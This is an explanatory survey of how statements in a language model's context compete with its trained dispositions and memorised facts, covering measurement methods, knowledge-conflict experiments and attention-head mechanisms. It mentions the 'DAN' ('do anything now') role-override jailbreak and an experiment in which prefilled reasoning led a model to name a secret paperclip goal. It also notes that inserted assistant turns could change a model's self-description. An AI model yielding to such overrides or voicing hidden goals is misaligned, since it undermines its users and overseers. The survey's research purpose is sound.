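# Conflicts between in-context statements and trained dispositions in language models

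## What does it mean for a model's context to conflict with its training?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learned in training, and they stay the same during a conversation. The context (or context window) is all the text the model can read when it produces its next word, including the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Weights and context usually favour the same reply, but they can conflict. For example, a conversation can contain the sentence "I never flatter" in a turn labelled as the model's, although training has given the model a strong tendency to praise whatever a user shows it. In such a conflict, the reply sometimes follows the statement in the context and sometimes follows the trained tendency, and the pattern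 is different for conflicts about facts than for conflicts about behaviour.

### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes how they generate text. The program running the model splits the input into tokens and turns them into lists of numbers. The model processes all of them together and gives a probability to every possible next token. The program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this loop stops when the model outputs a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

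A model computes probabilities for the next token, and a separate step picks one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model's output as a whole distribution, with no single "best" word. A setting called temperature controls how the token is picked. Low temperatures make the likeliest tokens even more likely, and at zero the program always picks the top one. At higher temperatures, the same model given the same text may praise a poem on one run and criticise it on the next.

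Each new token joins the input, so a model conditions on the start of its own reply as it produces the rest. It also conditions on its earlier replies. The model keeps no internal state between interactions (*Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25*, 2025). The software appends each finished reply to the context, and only that text carries over. A chat is therefore one long document with labels for the speakers, and an assistant turn is a stretch of it that carries the model's label. An experimenter can insert an assistant turn that the model never wrote, and the next-token probabilities will be the same as if the model had written those words in the same place.

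A few words written in the model's own voice can change how it continues. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. The experimenters began the model's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model named making paperclips as the goal, a common ambition of AI villains in fiction. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model drew on AI characters in the text it had learned from. The inserted words changed the model's reasoning, but its answer to the user was benign.

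### What each stage of training changes

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights over trillions of tokens of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The model memorises facts that it can state without help from the context (parametric knowledge) and learns to imitate many kinds of writer, but it does not yet answer questions reliably. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the same name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

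Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired replies. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the data are now questions with good answers, so it picks up the habit of answering. Preference training uses pairs of a better and a worse reply to the same question. Lambert stresses that, unlike supervised fine-tuning, it adjusts the model at the level of the whole reply and also shows the model what to avoid. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate model to score replies as human raters would. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and learns from the pairs directly. Both methods make preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes for the human-feedback version. If the raters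 like praise, the model will praise more, even if nobody intended it.

These later stages, together known as post-training, use far less text than pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training record of its Olmo 3 models, from which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The gap in training time is smaller. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the base version of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days to train and its post-training took about 9, though the 9 days include repeated runs of each stage with different settings.

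According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and the later stages teach it which format to use. This might suggest that post-training is shallow and that a little text could displace its results. Lambert rejects the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a broad set of tests, and developers now devote a growing share of their computing power to post-training. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines one persona, a coherent character with traits and a way of answering, out of the many that pretraining taught the model to imitate. On that view, other personas remain available, and the right text might call one up. Token counts from training don't settle how much text this takes, so it has to be tested by experiment.

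### A disposition as a probability

A trained disposition is a model's default tendency, resulting from its training, to behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation. It can be written as a probability, p(a | c), where a is the behaviour and c is the situation. For example, if a user shows the model a weak poem and asks "Is my poem good?", and the model praises the poem nine times out of ten, its disposition to praise in that situation is 0.9.

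Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, study propensities, which are much the same as dispositions, but they look for a single value that explains a model's behaviour across many situations. They place a model on a scale such as risk aversion and use logistic curves to link its position to success on a task. In one example, the model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the $10. Only a model between the two picks the $30 gamble, which is worth the most on average. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which suggests that some tendencies carry over from one task to another.

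Other work gives reason for caution about broad traits. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing questionnaires with behavioural tasks across dozens of models. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five persona prompts, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one. The prompt explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model 21%. These shares depend on the choice of personas (five near-identical prompts would have explained very little), but they show that a model's behaviour can vary a great deal with its context. It is therefore safer to describe a disposition together with the situation in which it appears. For example, the claim that a model praises weak poems when the author asks is easier to test than the broad claim that it flatters.

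A model's weights determine both its default behaviour and how it reacts to any text that someone adds. Two models might both praise the poem with probability 0.9, yet adding the sentence "I never flatter" might lower that to 0.85 in one and 0.2 in the other, because their weights differ. Developers deliberately shape this reaction. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, describe a key goal of post-training as making models resist contexts that would pull them into undesirable behaviour, while leaving them able to use information from the conversation. "Context beats weights" is therefore shorthand for added text reversing the default behaviour, since the same weights produce both the default and the reversal.

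### Measuring the effect of a statement

Let s be the added statement. Its effect on the behaviour is

logit p(a | c, s) − logit p(a | c),

where logit p, the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has 2.20, and 0.99 has 4.60. Below one half the values are the same with a minus sign, so 0.1 has −2.20. The statement wins when the log-odds change sign, that is, when a behaviour that was more likely than not becomes less likely than not, or the reverse.

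If "I never flatter" lowers the probability of praise from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, an effect of −1.79, but praise is still more likely than not. If the probability falls to 0.2, the log-odds fall to −1.39, an effect of −3.58, and the statement overrides the default. A larger effect doesn't always override the default, however. A fall from 0.999 to 0.9 is an effect of −4.71 but leaves praise more likely than not, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 overrides the default with an effect of only −0.40. The number of defaults overridden therefore depends as much on the strength of the defaults as on the strength of the statements.

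The logarithm is there because it lets prior tendency and evidence add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it assigned a probability to a concept, such as a persona, and updated it by Bayes' rule:

log-odds after reading the text = log-odds before + log [p(text | concept) / p(text | not concept)].

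The prior term, b, is the log-odds before any demonstration. The last term is the evidence, which is positive if the text is more probable under the concept than without it. When the behaviour follows the concept directly, the evidence is the effect defined above.

Researchers obtain the probabilities in different ways. Bigelow and colleagues asked questions with "Yes" or "No" as the only answers and read the probability of each word directly from the model. For longer replies, researchers have to count how often the behaviour appears. Camassa and Shiller did this with 35 sets of questions for each model in each condition, at temperature zero. A rate of 0 out of 35 has no finite log-odds, so in that case researchers can say only that the probability of seeing the behaviour is low.

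Looking only at a model's top answer hides how probable that answer was. At temperature zero, a Yes with probability 0.51 looks the same as a Yes with probability 0.99. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) put a false claim in front of each of 500 questions about official languages, for instance that the official language of Brazil is French. With the model they tested, Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, some claims greatly raised the probability of the false answer without making it the top one. Their basic score is the change in the probability of a chosen answer. An older measure, the persuasion score in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), shows how far the whole distribution of answers moves but not in which direction. The difference in log-odds shows the direction, and it also registers changes near 0 and 1 that look tiny as differences in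 probability.

### Four kinds of text that can oppose training

Text that opposes a default can take several forms. In the earlier example, a user asks the model that praises weak poems, "Is my poem good?"

| Kind of text | Example in the context | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | "Every second line of this poem breaks the metre." | Information about the world |
| Instruction | "Do not flatter me." | A request for a certain behaviour |
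| Demonstration (shot) | An earlier assistant turn that answered the same question about another weak poem with "No, the rhymes are forced." | An instance of the behaviour |
| Self-statement | An earlier assistant turn that contains "I never flatter." | A description of the model itself |

In experiments on facts, the claim usually contradicts something the model has memorised, as with French in Brazil. In the other rows, the context opposes a disposition. A self-statement is easy to confuse with a demonstration because it is usually written in the first person in an assistant turn. Camassa and Shiller, for example, instructed models to answer every question with "I love being helpful" and then inserted assistant turns that read "I hate being helpful". The inserted line is worded as a self-statement but works as a demonstration, because the experiment tested whether the model would output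 the same line again. It did not measure whether the model gives less help after such a line.

Whether a model's statements about itself outweigh its training is a separate question, and it matters because assistants often describe themselves in conversation. If these statements do outweigh training, a model that says "I never flatter" early in a conversation would give more candid replies later, and anyone able to insert an assistant turn could change the model's behavior by changing its self-description. If they don't, the statements only describe the model, accurately or not, and a user who relies on them may be badly misled.

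There is some reason to expect statements about a model to influence its behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. But training on those sentences changed the model's weights, whereas a sentence in the context leaves the weights unchanged and can act only as evidence.

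A self-statement such as "I never flatter" may be rather weak evidence. On the Bayesian account, it lowers the probability of praise only to the extent that a candid speaker is more likely to say it than a flatterer, and flatterers say such things too. If both were equally likely to say it, it would have no effect. If a candid speaker were three times as likely to say it, the log-odds of praise would fall by 1.10, and a 0.9 probability of praise would become 0.75. Praise would become less likely than not only if a candid speaker were more than nine times as likely to say it. Bigelow and colleagues tested their model on demonstrations, so applying it to self-statements is conjecture.

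## When does a model follow its context over a fact it has memorised?

A model usually follows its context over a memorised fact if the context is a single fluent passage and nothing else in the prompt favours the memorised answer. It does so less often if the passage reads oddly, if other text supports the memorised answer, or if the task calls for the model's own knowledge. Early studies seemed to disagree about how often models keep to memorised answers, largely because the researchers constructed the conflicts differently.

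### The standard experiment

Most of these studies share a procedure. The experimenter first asks questions with no supporting text to find out what the model has memorised, and drops the ones it can't answer, since they involve no conflict. For each remaining question, the experimenter writes or finds a passage that supports a different answer, puts it in the context and asks again. The new reply may match the passage, the memorised answer, or neither.

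Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Poland?" and the model answers Warsaw. The experimenter then gives it the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and repeats the question. London counts as following the context, Warsaw as keeping to memory, and Kraków as neither. If 100 such questions produce 60 answers from the context, 20 from memory and 20 others, the context-following rate is 60%. Many papers report a different measure:

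memorisation ratio = memorised answers / (memorised answers + answers from the context).

Here the memorisation ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio excludes the 20 other answers, so a model can have a low ratio and still misread many passages. Neither measure shows how probable each answer was.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) created conflicts by swapping names in passages. For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the original passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When the researchers replaced Germany with Taiwan, the model still answered Germany. They started from questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, so they did not test memory on its own. Their main models were versions of T5, an older language model,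 fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage, rather than chat assistants.

The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the substituted one rarely more than half the time. The version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Models trained on less relevant passages ignored the passage more often. When the researchers added name-swapped passages to the training data, the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers had appeared in training. On questions whose answers had not appeared there, the ratio was already 1.5% before this change.

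Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, thought that name-swapped passages might be too easy to reject. For example, replacing Washington D.C. with London gives "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where the rest of the sentence still describes Washington. They instead had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting each false answer. One passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions its royal palace and a government website.

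The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model first answered each question from memory and wrote background text to support its answer. A separate program then checked that this text supported the model's answer and that the opposing passage supported the opposing answer. The researchers also showed each model its own background text and dropped the question if the model changed its answer. In the main test, each model had to choose between its memorised answer, the opposing answer and "Uncertain".

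The models often answered from memory when given name-swapped passages, as in the earlier work, but mostly switched to the passage's answer when the passage was fluent. When they read two fluent opposing passages, their memorisation ratios ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. The range was 2.6% to 44.9% on StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer takes several steps of reasoning, so the models sometimes answered from memory even when the passages were fluent. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model had kept its memorised answer despite a single opposing passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that did not contradict the memory strongly and directly.

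*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares 47% of answers kept from memory in the 2021 study with 96% context-following in the 2023 study. Longpre and colleagues' headline results are the "up to 20%" and "up to 75%" above, and 96% fits ChatGPT on PopQA but not all of Xie and colleagues' models. The gap between the studies is real, but its size means little because they also used different models and kept different questions. Xie and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that fluency matters, because they gave the same models both kinds of passage.

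### When passages support both sides

Xie and colleagues also showed the models two passages together, one supporting the memorised answer and one opposing it. On PopQA, the memorisation ratio ranged from 43.0% for ChatGPT to 65.4% for GPT-4. With one supporting passage against two opposing ones, GPT-4's ratio was still 50.3%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with existing beliefs.

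This is compatible with the high rate of context-following when models saw only opposing passages. In that test, only the weights supported the memorised answer, whereas in the mixed test a passage supported it too. A model that picks the memorised answer in the mixed test is therefore still following a passage in its context, and much of the rise in the ratio may be due to the extra text rather than to memory.

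A reader with no memory of the subject would choose each side about half the time. On PopQA, six of the eight models chose the memorised answer more often than that, though some only slightly, and ChatGPT chose it less often. The bias towards memorised answers was clearer for well-known subjects, where GPT-4's ratio reached about 80%. For some models, the order of the passages had a larger effect. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting the memorised answer came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

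When a model sees one passage that supports its memorised answer and one that opposes it, the opposing passage seems to influence the model more, perhaps because a passage that repeats what the model has already memorised adds little. If the two passages had cancelled out, the model should have given its memorised answer nearly every time, since the researchers had kept only memorised answers that survived their checks.

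### Real documents

When a retrieved document contradicts a model in ordinary use, the document is often right, because the model may have learned something false or the world may have changed since its training. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the usual design in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They looked for questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then gave it a real document with the correct answer.

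The researchers first removed the questions that the model had answered correctly, using a program that recognises equivalent answers in different words. They then removed any wrong answer that the document did not contradict, such as one that was merely too broad. An example of a conflict is the question of which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The memorised answer is malaria, but the document describes him catching cholera.

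Across six question sets, Llama2-7B kept its memorised wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of conflicts, Mistral-7B in 0.1% to 3.3%, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer in 77.0% of cases and a new wrong answer in 21.3%, so it misread the document far more often than it repeated the answer it had memorised.

In the few cases where the model kept its wrong memorised answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, one document named Coldplay as the headline act at a Super Bowl halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest. When asked who the main performer was, the model still answered Beyoncé. When the memorised answer appeared in the document, Llama2-7B was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep it, depending on the question set, and Mixtral-8x7B was 2.1 to 10.0 points more likely.

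Kortukov and colleagues then tested whether the presence of the memorised answer in the prompt caused the failures. Masking it in the document lowered the share of retained answers by less than two percentage points. Adding it after the document, under the label "Unrelated text", had a larger effect, raising the share from 0.4% to 12.0% for Llama2-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Part of that rise may have little to do with memory, since a model could copy any name just before the question.

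The low failure rates suggest that models seldom ignore a good document, but the selection of questions probably lowered those rates. When a model has a fact wrong, its training data may have contained little about it, so a document may override its memory more easily than when it has the fact right. Jeripity Venkata found such a difference in one of five newer models, Llama 4 Maverick. When a prompt restated the model's earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model followed the contradiction in 83.0% of cases where its answer had been wrong and in 56.6% where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

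### What the task asks for

In the experiments so far, the model was supposed to use the passage. Other tasks call for the model's own knowledge, or both. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicts the same and varied the task. They tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models on questions with more than one defensible answer. They treated an answer as memorised only if the model gave it under every rewording of the question and rejected the alternative.

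The experiments also varied how plausible the opposing passage was. One example concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's memorised explanation involves a boulder from an asteroid, a plausible opposing passage attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

Conflict between the passage and a model's memory made little difference when the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question. But all the models did worse with a contradictory passage when they had to answer from it in their own words. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its memory than with one that agreed with its memory. Memory still affected the models' answers despite instructions to ignore it.

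GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error, relying on the passage when the task was to disregard it and answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. Stronger or weaker instructions changed the scores but not this order. GPT-5.2 therefore relied too much on memory in one task and too much on the passage in another, so a general preference for either doesn't explain both results. Nor does a more plausible passage always improve accuracy, since the plausible contradictions led to the lowest score in this task.

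Whether a model follows its context matters when it grades another model's answers, because it has to go by the reference answer it receives and not by its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human graders on 50 examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, GPT-4o's agreement with the humans was 0.79, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. GPT-4o's task was to check whether the reply matched that answer. The reply did match, but GPT-4o rejected it, understandably, because it also repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth.

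### How certain the memory is

Jeripity Venkata argues that whether a model follows its context less often over a well-known fact than over an obscure one depends on the situation. He tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, sorted into three equal groups by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question he used one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the correct director is Gus Trikonis).

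In the simplest condition, the prompt gave the false sentence and then the question. In a second condition, the model had answered the question in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then introduced the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. A smaller test used 100 of the questions and told the model which source to trust. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence.

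| Model | Sentence alone: obscure / well-known subjects | After the model's own answer: obscure / well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |

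When given only the sentence, four of the models almost always followed it, however well known the subject was. After giving their own answer, all except Gemini resisted it much more when the subject was well known. When told to use only the document, every model followed it essentially 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, their rates fell to those in the last column, which appear to exclude replies that matched neither answer. The paper's more detailed figures imply rates between 5% and 63% over all 100 questions.

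The instruction had the largest effect in the study for most of the models, and certainty mattered again when it was given. When told to use its own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 55.9% of obscure subjects and 27.3% of well-known ones. Certainty may still play a part when a model reads a passage without the instruction, because a rate near 100% can hide a difference. The false answer could be less probable for a famous film than for an obscure one and still be the most probable answer for both.

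Jeripity Venkata also did not remove questions that the models couldn't answer, and without any document they answered only 40% to 62% correctly. Some of the difference between obscure and well-known subjects may therefore reflect whether the models knew the answer at all. He attributes part of the extra resistance to the model's answer appearing in its own assistant turn. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when a user message reminded it of its answer, and 84.0% of the time when the answer was in an assistant turn. But only the prompt with the assistant turn announced that a new source disagreed, and that warning alone could have made the model more resistant.

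Jeripity Venkata's results for answering from memory look very different from Sun and colleagues'. GPT-5.5 almost never followed his false sentence, whereas a plausible passage in Sun and colleagues' study led GPT-5.2 to abandon its memorised answer in most cases. The studies used different texts as well as different models. Sun and colleagues used whole passages supporting a defensible answer, while Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence and warned in the prompt that the document might contain errors.

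### Size, wording and post-training

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested whether larger models, which have memorised more, are also more likely to follow memory over context. The study covered 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using prompts like the Poland example above. It repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on capital cities and added questions about athletes, authors, companies and official languages.

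Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all 31 models. Some of this only reflects gaps in what the small models had learned. Several couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give. But the correlation also held for capitals and official languages, which most of the models had learned well. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was also clearly more common for countries whose names appear often in ordinary text. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the frequency of the name made no difference. It may have been trained on so much text that it learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or the word counts used to measure frequency may not match its training data.

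Wording had a far larger effect than either, and can almost entirely determine whether a model follows its context. After reading a false claim about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer to "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" or its equivalent for other countries. When the prompt instead ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the memorised answer 95.0% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 percentage points, but the full results show 95.)

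The text around the claim also mattered. Expanding the false claim into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow it, typically by 19 points. Stating the claim twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% context-following, even though an exact copy adds no new information. Placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question had no consistent effect. It raised context-following from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model and lowered it by 38.8 points in a model from another family.

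In 2024, Goyal and colleagues reported that instruction fine-tuning can first raise a model's reliance on context and then lower it, a pattern they called context-parametric inversion. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the share of memorised answers did not change in a consistent direction. It fell by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 models. In the Ministral-3 family, it rose by 20.9 points in the versions trained to follow instructions and fell by 5.0 in those trained to reason.

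This comparison can't confirm or refute the inversion, because it includes no measurements from the middle of training, where the rise and fall would show. The researchers also tested the post-trained models outside their normal setting, having them continue raw text without the labels that mark a conversation and limiting them to ten tokens. They did this to give every model the same prompt, but an assistant might treat a false claim differently in an ordinary chat. Still, the large differences between families make it unsafe to assume that post-training favours either source.

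### From facts to behaviour

Some of these findings about facts should also apply to conflicts over behaviour. Experimenters still need to measure what the model does by default, because a statement such as "I never flatter" creates no conflict in a model that doesn't flatter. Strong dispositions may be harder to override than weak ones, just as well-known facts are often harder to override than obscure ones. Because the words "Of course" can reverse a model's answer about a capital city, a study of flattery should ask for opinions in more than one way.

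The high context-following rates are much less likely to carry over to statements about the model's own habits. A passage about the world can be right when the model is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the 2026 World Cup final, in which Spain beat Argentina, the champions that an older model would name. A model that reads about the match has good reason to answer "Spain", since the result came after its training. A statement such as "I never flatter" can't correct the model in this way, because nothing that happened after training could have stopped it flattering while its weights stayed the same. If the model learned to flatter in training, the statement is false unless reading it changes how the model replies.

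A factual passage also contains the answer, so to follow the report of the final, the model only has to repeat a name already in its context. The statement "I never flatter" doesn't contain a verdict on a weak poem, so the model would have to work out what a candid critic would write and then write it. None of the experiments on facts tested this step.

Post-training is also meant to make models treat the two cases differently. Kortukov and colleagues give the example of a message telling the model that it is now "DAN", short for "do anything now", which should not get it to explain how to build a bomb. A model trained this way could follow almost any document about a film director and still disregard a sentence about itself.

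## What happens inside the network when context and memory disagree?

When a passage contradicts a memorised fact, some parts of the network raise the score of the passage's answer and others raise the score of the memorised one. The model is more likely to give the answer with the higher total score. Researchers identify these parts by switching them off or scaling them and seeing how the answer changes. Early results suggested that each part raised the score of answers from only one source, but later work found parts that raise the passage's answer in one prompt and the memorised answer in another.

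### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every token so far and brings in information mainly from those with the highest weights. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately, and many researchers regard these networks as the main store of memorised facts. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 48 layers and 1,200 heads.

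Heads and feed-forward layers add their outputs to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final token and converts it into a score for every word it could produce next. These scores determine the probabilities. For two rival answers, such as Rome and Paris,

log [p(Rome) / p(Paris)] = score(Rome) − score(Paris).

Suppose the heads that copy from the passage add 4 to the score of Rome, and everything else adds 3 to the score of Paris. The difference is 1, so Rome is about 2.7 times as probable as Paris. If Rome and Paris were the only possible answers, this difference would be the log-odds of Rome.

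### One question, layer by layer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They switched off the attention heads or feed-forward blocks in a few neighbouring layers at a time, then blocked the final token from attending to particular words.

The early feed-forward layers seem to add information about each word to its vector. Switching them off changed the answer's probability considerably, while switching off the late ones had little or no effect. The final token then picks up the question's relation ("capital of"), followed by its subject ("France"). In the later layers, attention heads at the final token bring in the two answers. When the model was going to answer Paris, blocking access to "Rome" in the passage made Paris more probable, and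 blocking access to "France" there made it less probable. The heads therefore copy Rome directly from the passage, but get Paris from the vector for "France", to which earlier layers have added facts about the country.

Newer models also separate the two answers late. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the final scoring step to every layer's output, and in all four model families the two answers' scores clearly separated only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) cautions that this technique is less reliable in early layers, so it might miss an earlier separation. Some recall also happens outside the feed-forward layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that produced some capital cities from a country's initial vector, before any feed-forward layer had changed it.

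Jin and colleagues also added a true sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", before the false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the memorised answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied Paris from the true sentence instead of getting it from the vector for "France". This supports the suspicion that much of the apparent confirmation bias in mixed passages comes from the extra text and not from memory, at least in this old model.

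In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found that the passage can reduce memory's contribution to the answer as well as add its own. They tested models that read both text and images, and identified the subject of each question by name or by picture. Gemma-3-12B gave its memorised country instead of the passage's false one in 2.2% of cases when the prompt named a building, and in 83.0% when the prompt showed a photograph of it. The gap varied widely between models and types of question, and Gemma-3-27B had almost none.

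The researchers explain this by timing. A name is quick to process, so early attention to the passage can weaken the feed-forward layers that would recall the fact. A photograph takes more layers to recognise, and by then those feed-forward layers have already run. To test this, the researchers stopped the tokens of a name from attending to the passage, and the model shifted strongly towards the memorised answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they also restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, so with named subjects the model follows the passage largely because the passage weakens recall.

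### Heads that favour one source

The search for the attention heads responsible began with *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The paper measured how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the score of a country's memorised capital and to the score of a false capital given in the prompt. Some heads consistently favoured the memorised answer (memory heads), and others favoured the answer in the prompt (in-context heads, or context heads in later work).

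Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 reversed its contribution. Over 62,992 prompts, answers from the context rose from 26% to 86.2% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%.

This head was probably not a general switch between memory and context. Its weights mainly favoured geographical words. The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects, where it reduced both memorised answers and answers from the context and produced more replies that matched neither.

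Jin and colleagues had wider success by removing several heads at once. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average rate of memorised answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing memory heads raised the rate of context-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. These results made a head's role seem fixed, at least for simple conflicts of this kind.

### Heads that change role

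Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested that assumption by varying the form of the conflict. One version of each prompt contained a single false sentence, as in the earlier studies, and another contained a coherent paragraph supporting the same kind of false answer. They used six models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, but did most of the detailed analysis on Gemma-2B, using prompts about capital cities. In that analysis, they set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in each answer's probability. The table shows the change in the false answer's probability for the four heads whose removal raised that probability most in the single-sentence version. The memorised answer's probability always moved in the opposite direction, by 0.03 to 0.09.

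| Head removed (layer, number) | Change with a single false sentence | Change with a coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The effect reversed for two of the four heads. Head 9, 3 suppressed the false answer when the prompt contained a bare sentence and supported it when the prompt contained a paragraph. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes only what a head does in one kind of prompt.

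Some of the reversal may be a side effect of damaging the network. When Li and colleagues removed whole attention or feed-forward modules, nearly every removal made the memorised answer less probable when there was no conflict and more probable when a coherent paragraph contradicted it. In both cases the model's usual answer became less probable, as one would expect from almost any damage. But damage alone doesn't easily explain why removing the other two heads in the table still raised the probability of the context answer when the prompt contained a paragraph.

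The effects of removing several heads were not additive either. With coherent paragraphs, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by how much removing each one helped the memorised answer. Removing the top head raised its probability to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. The choice of scale can't explain the drop from 0.24 to 0.14, because log-odds fall whenever probability falls.

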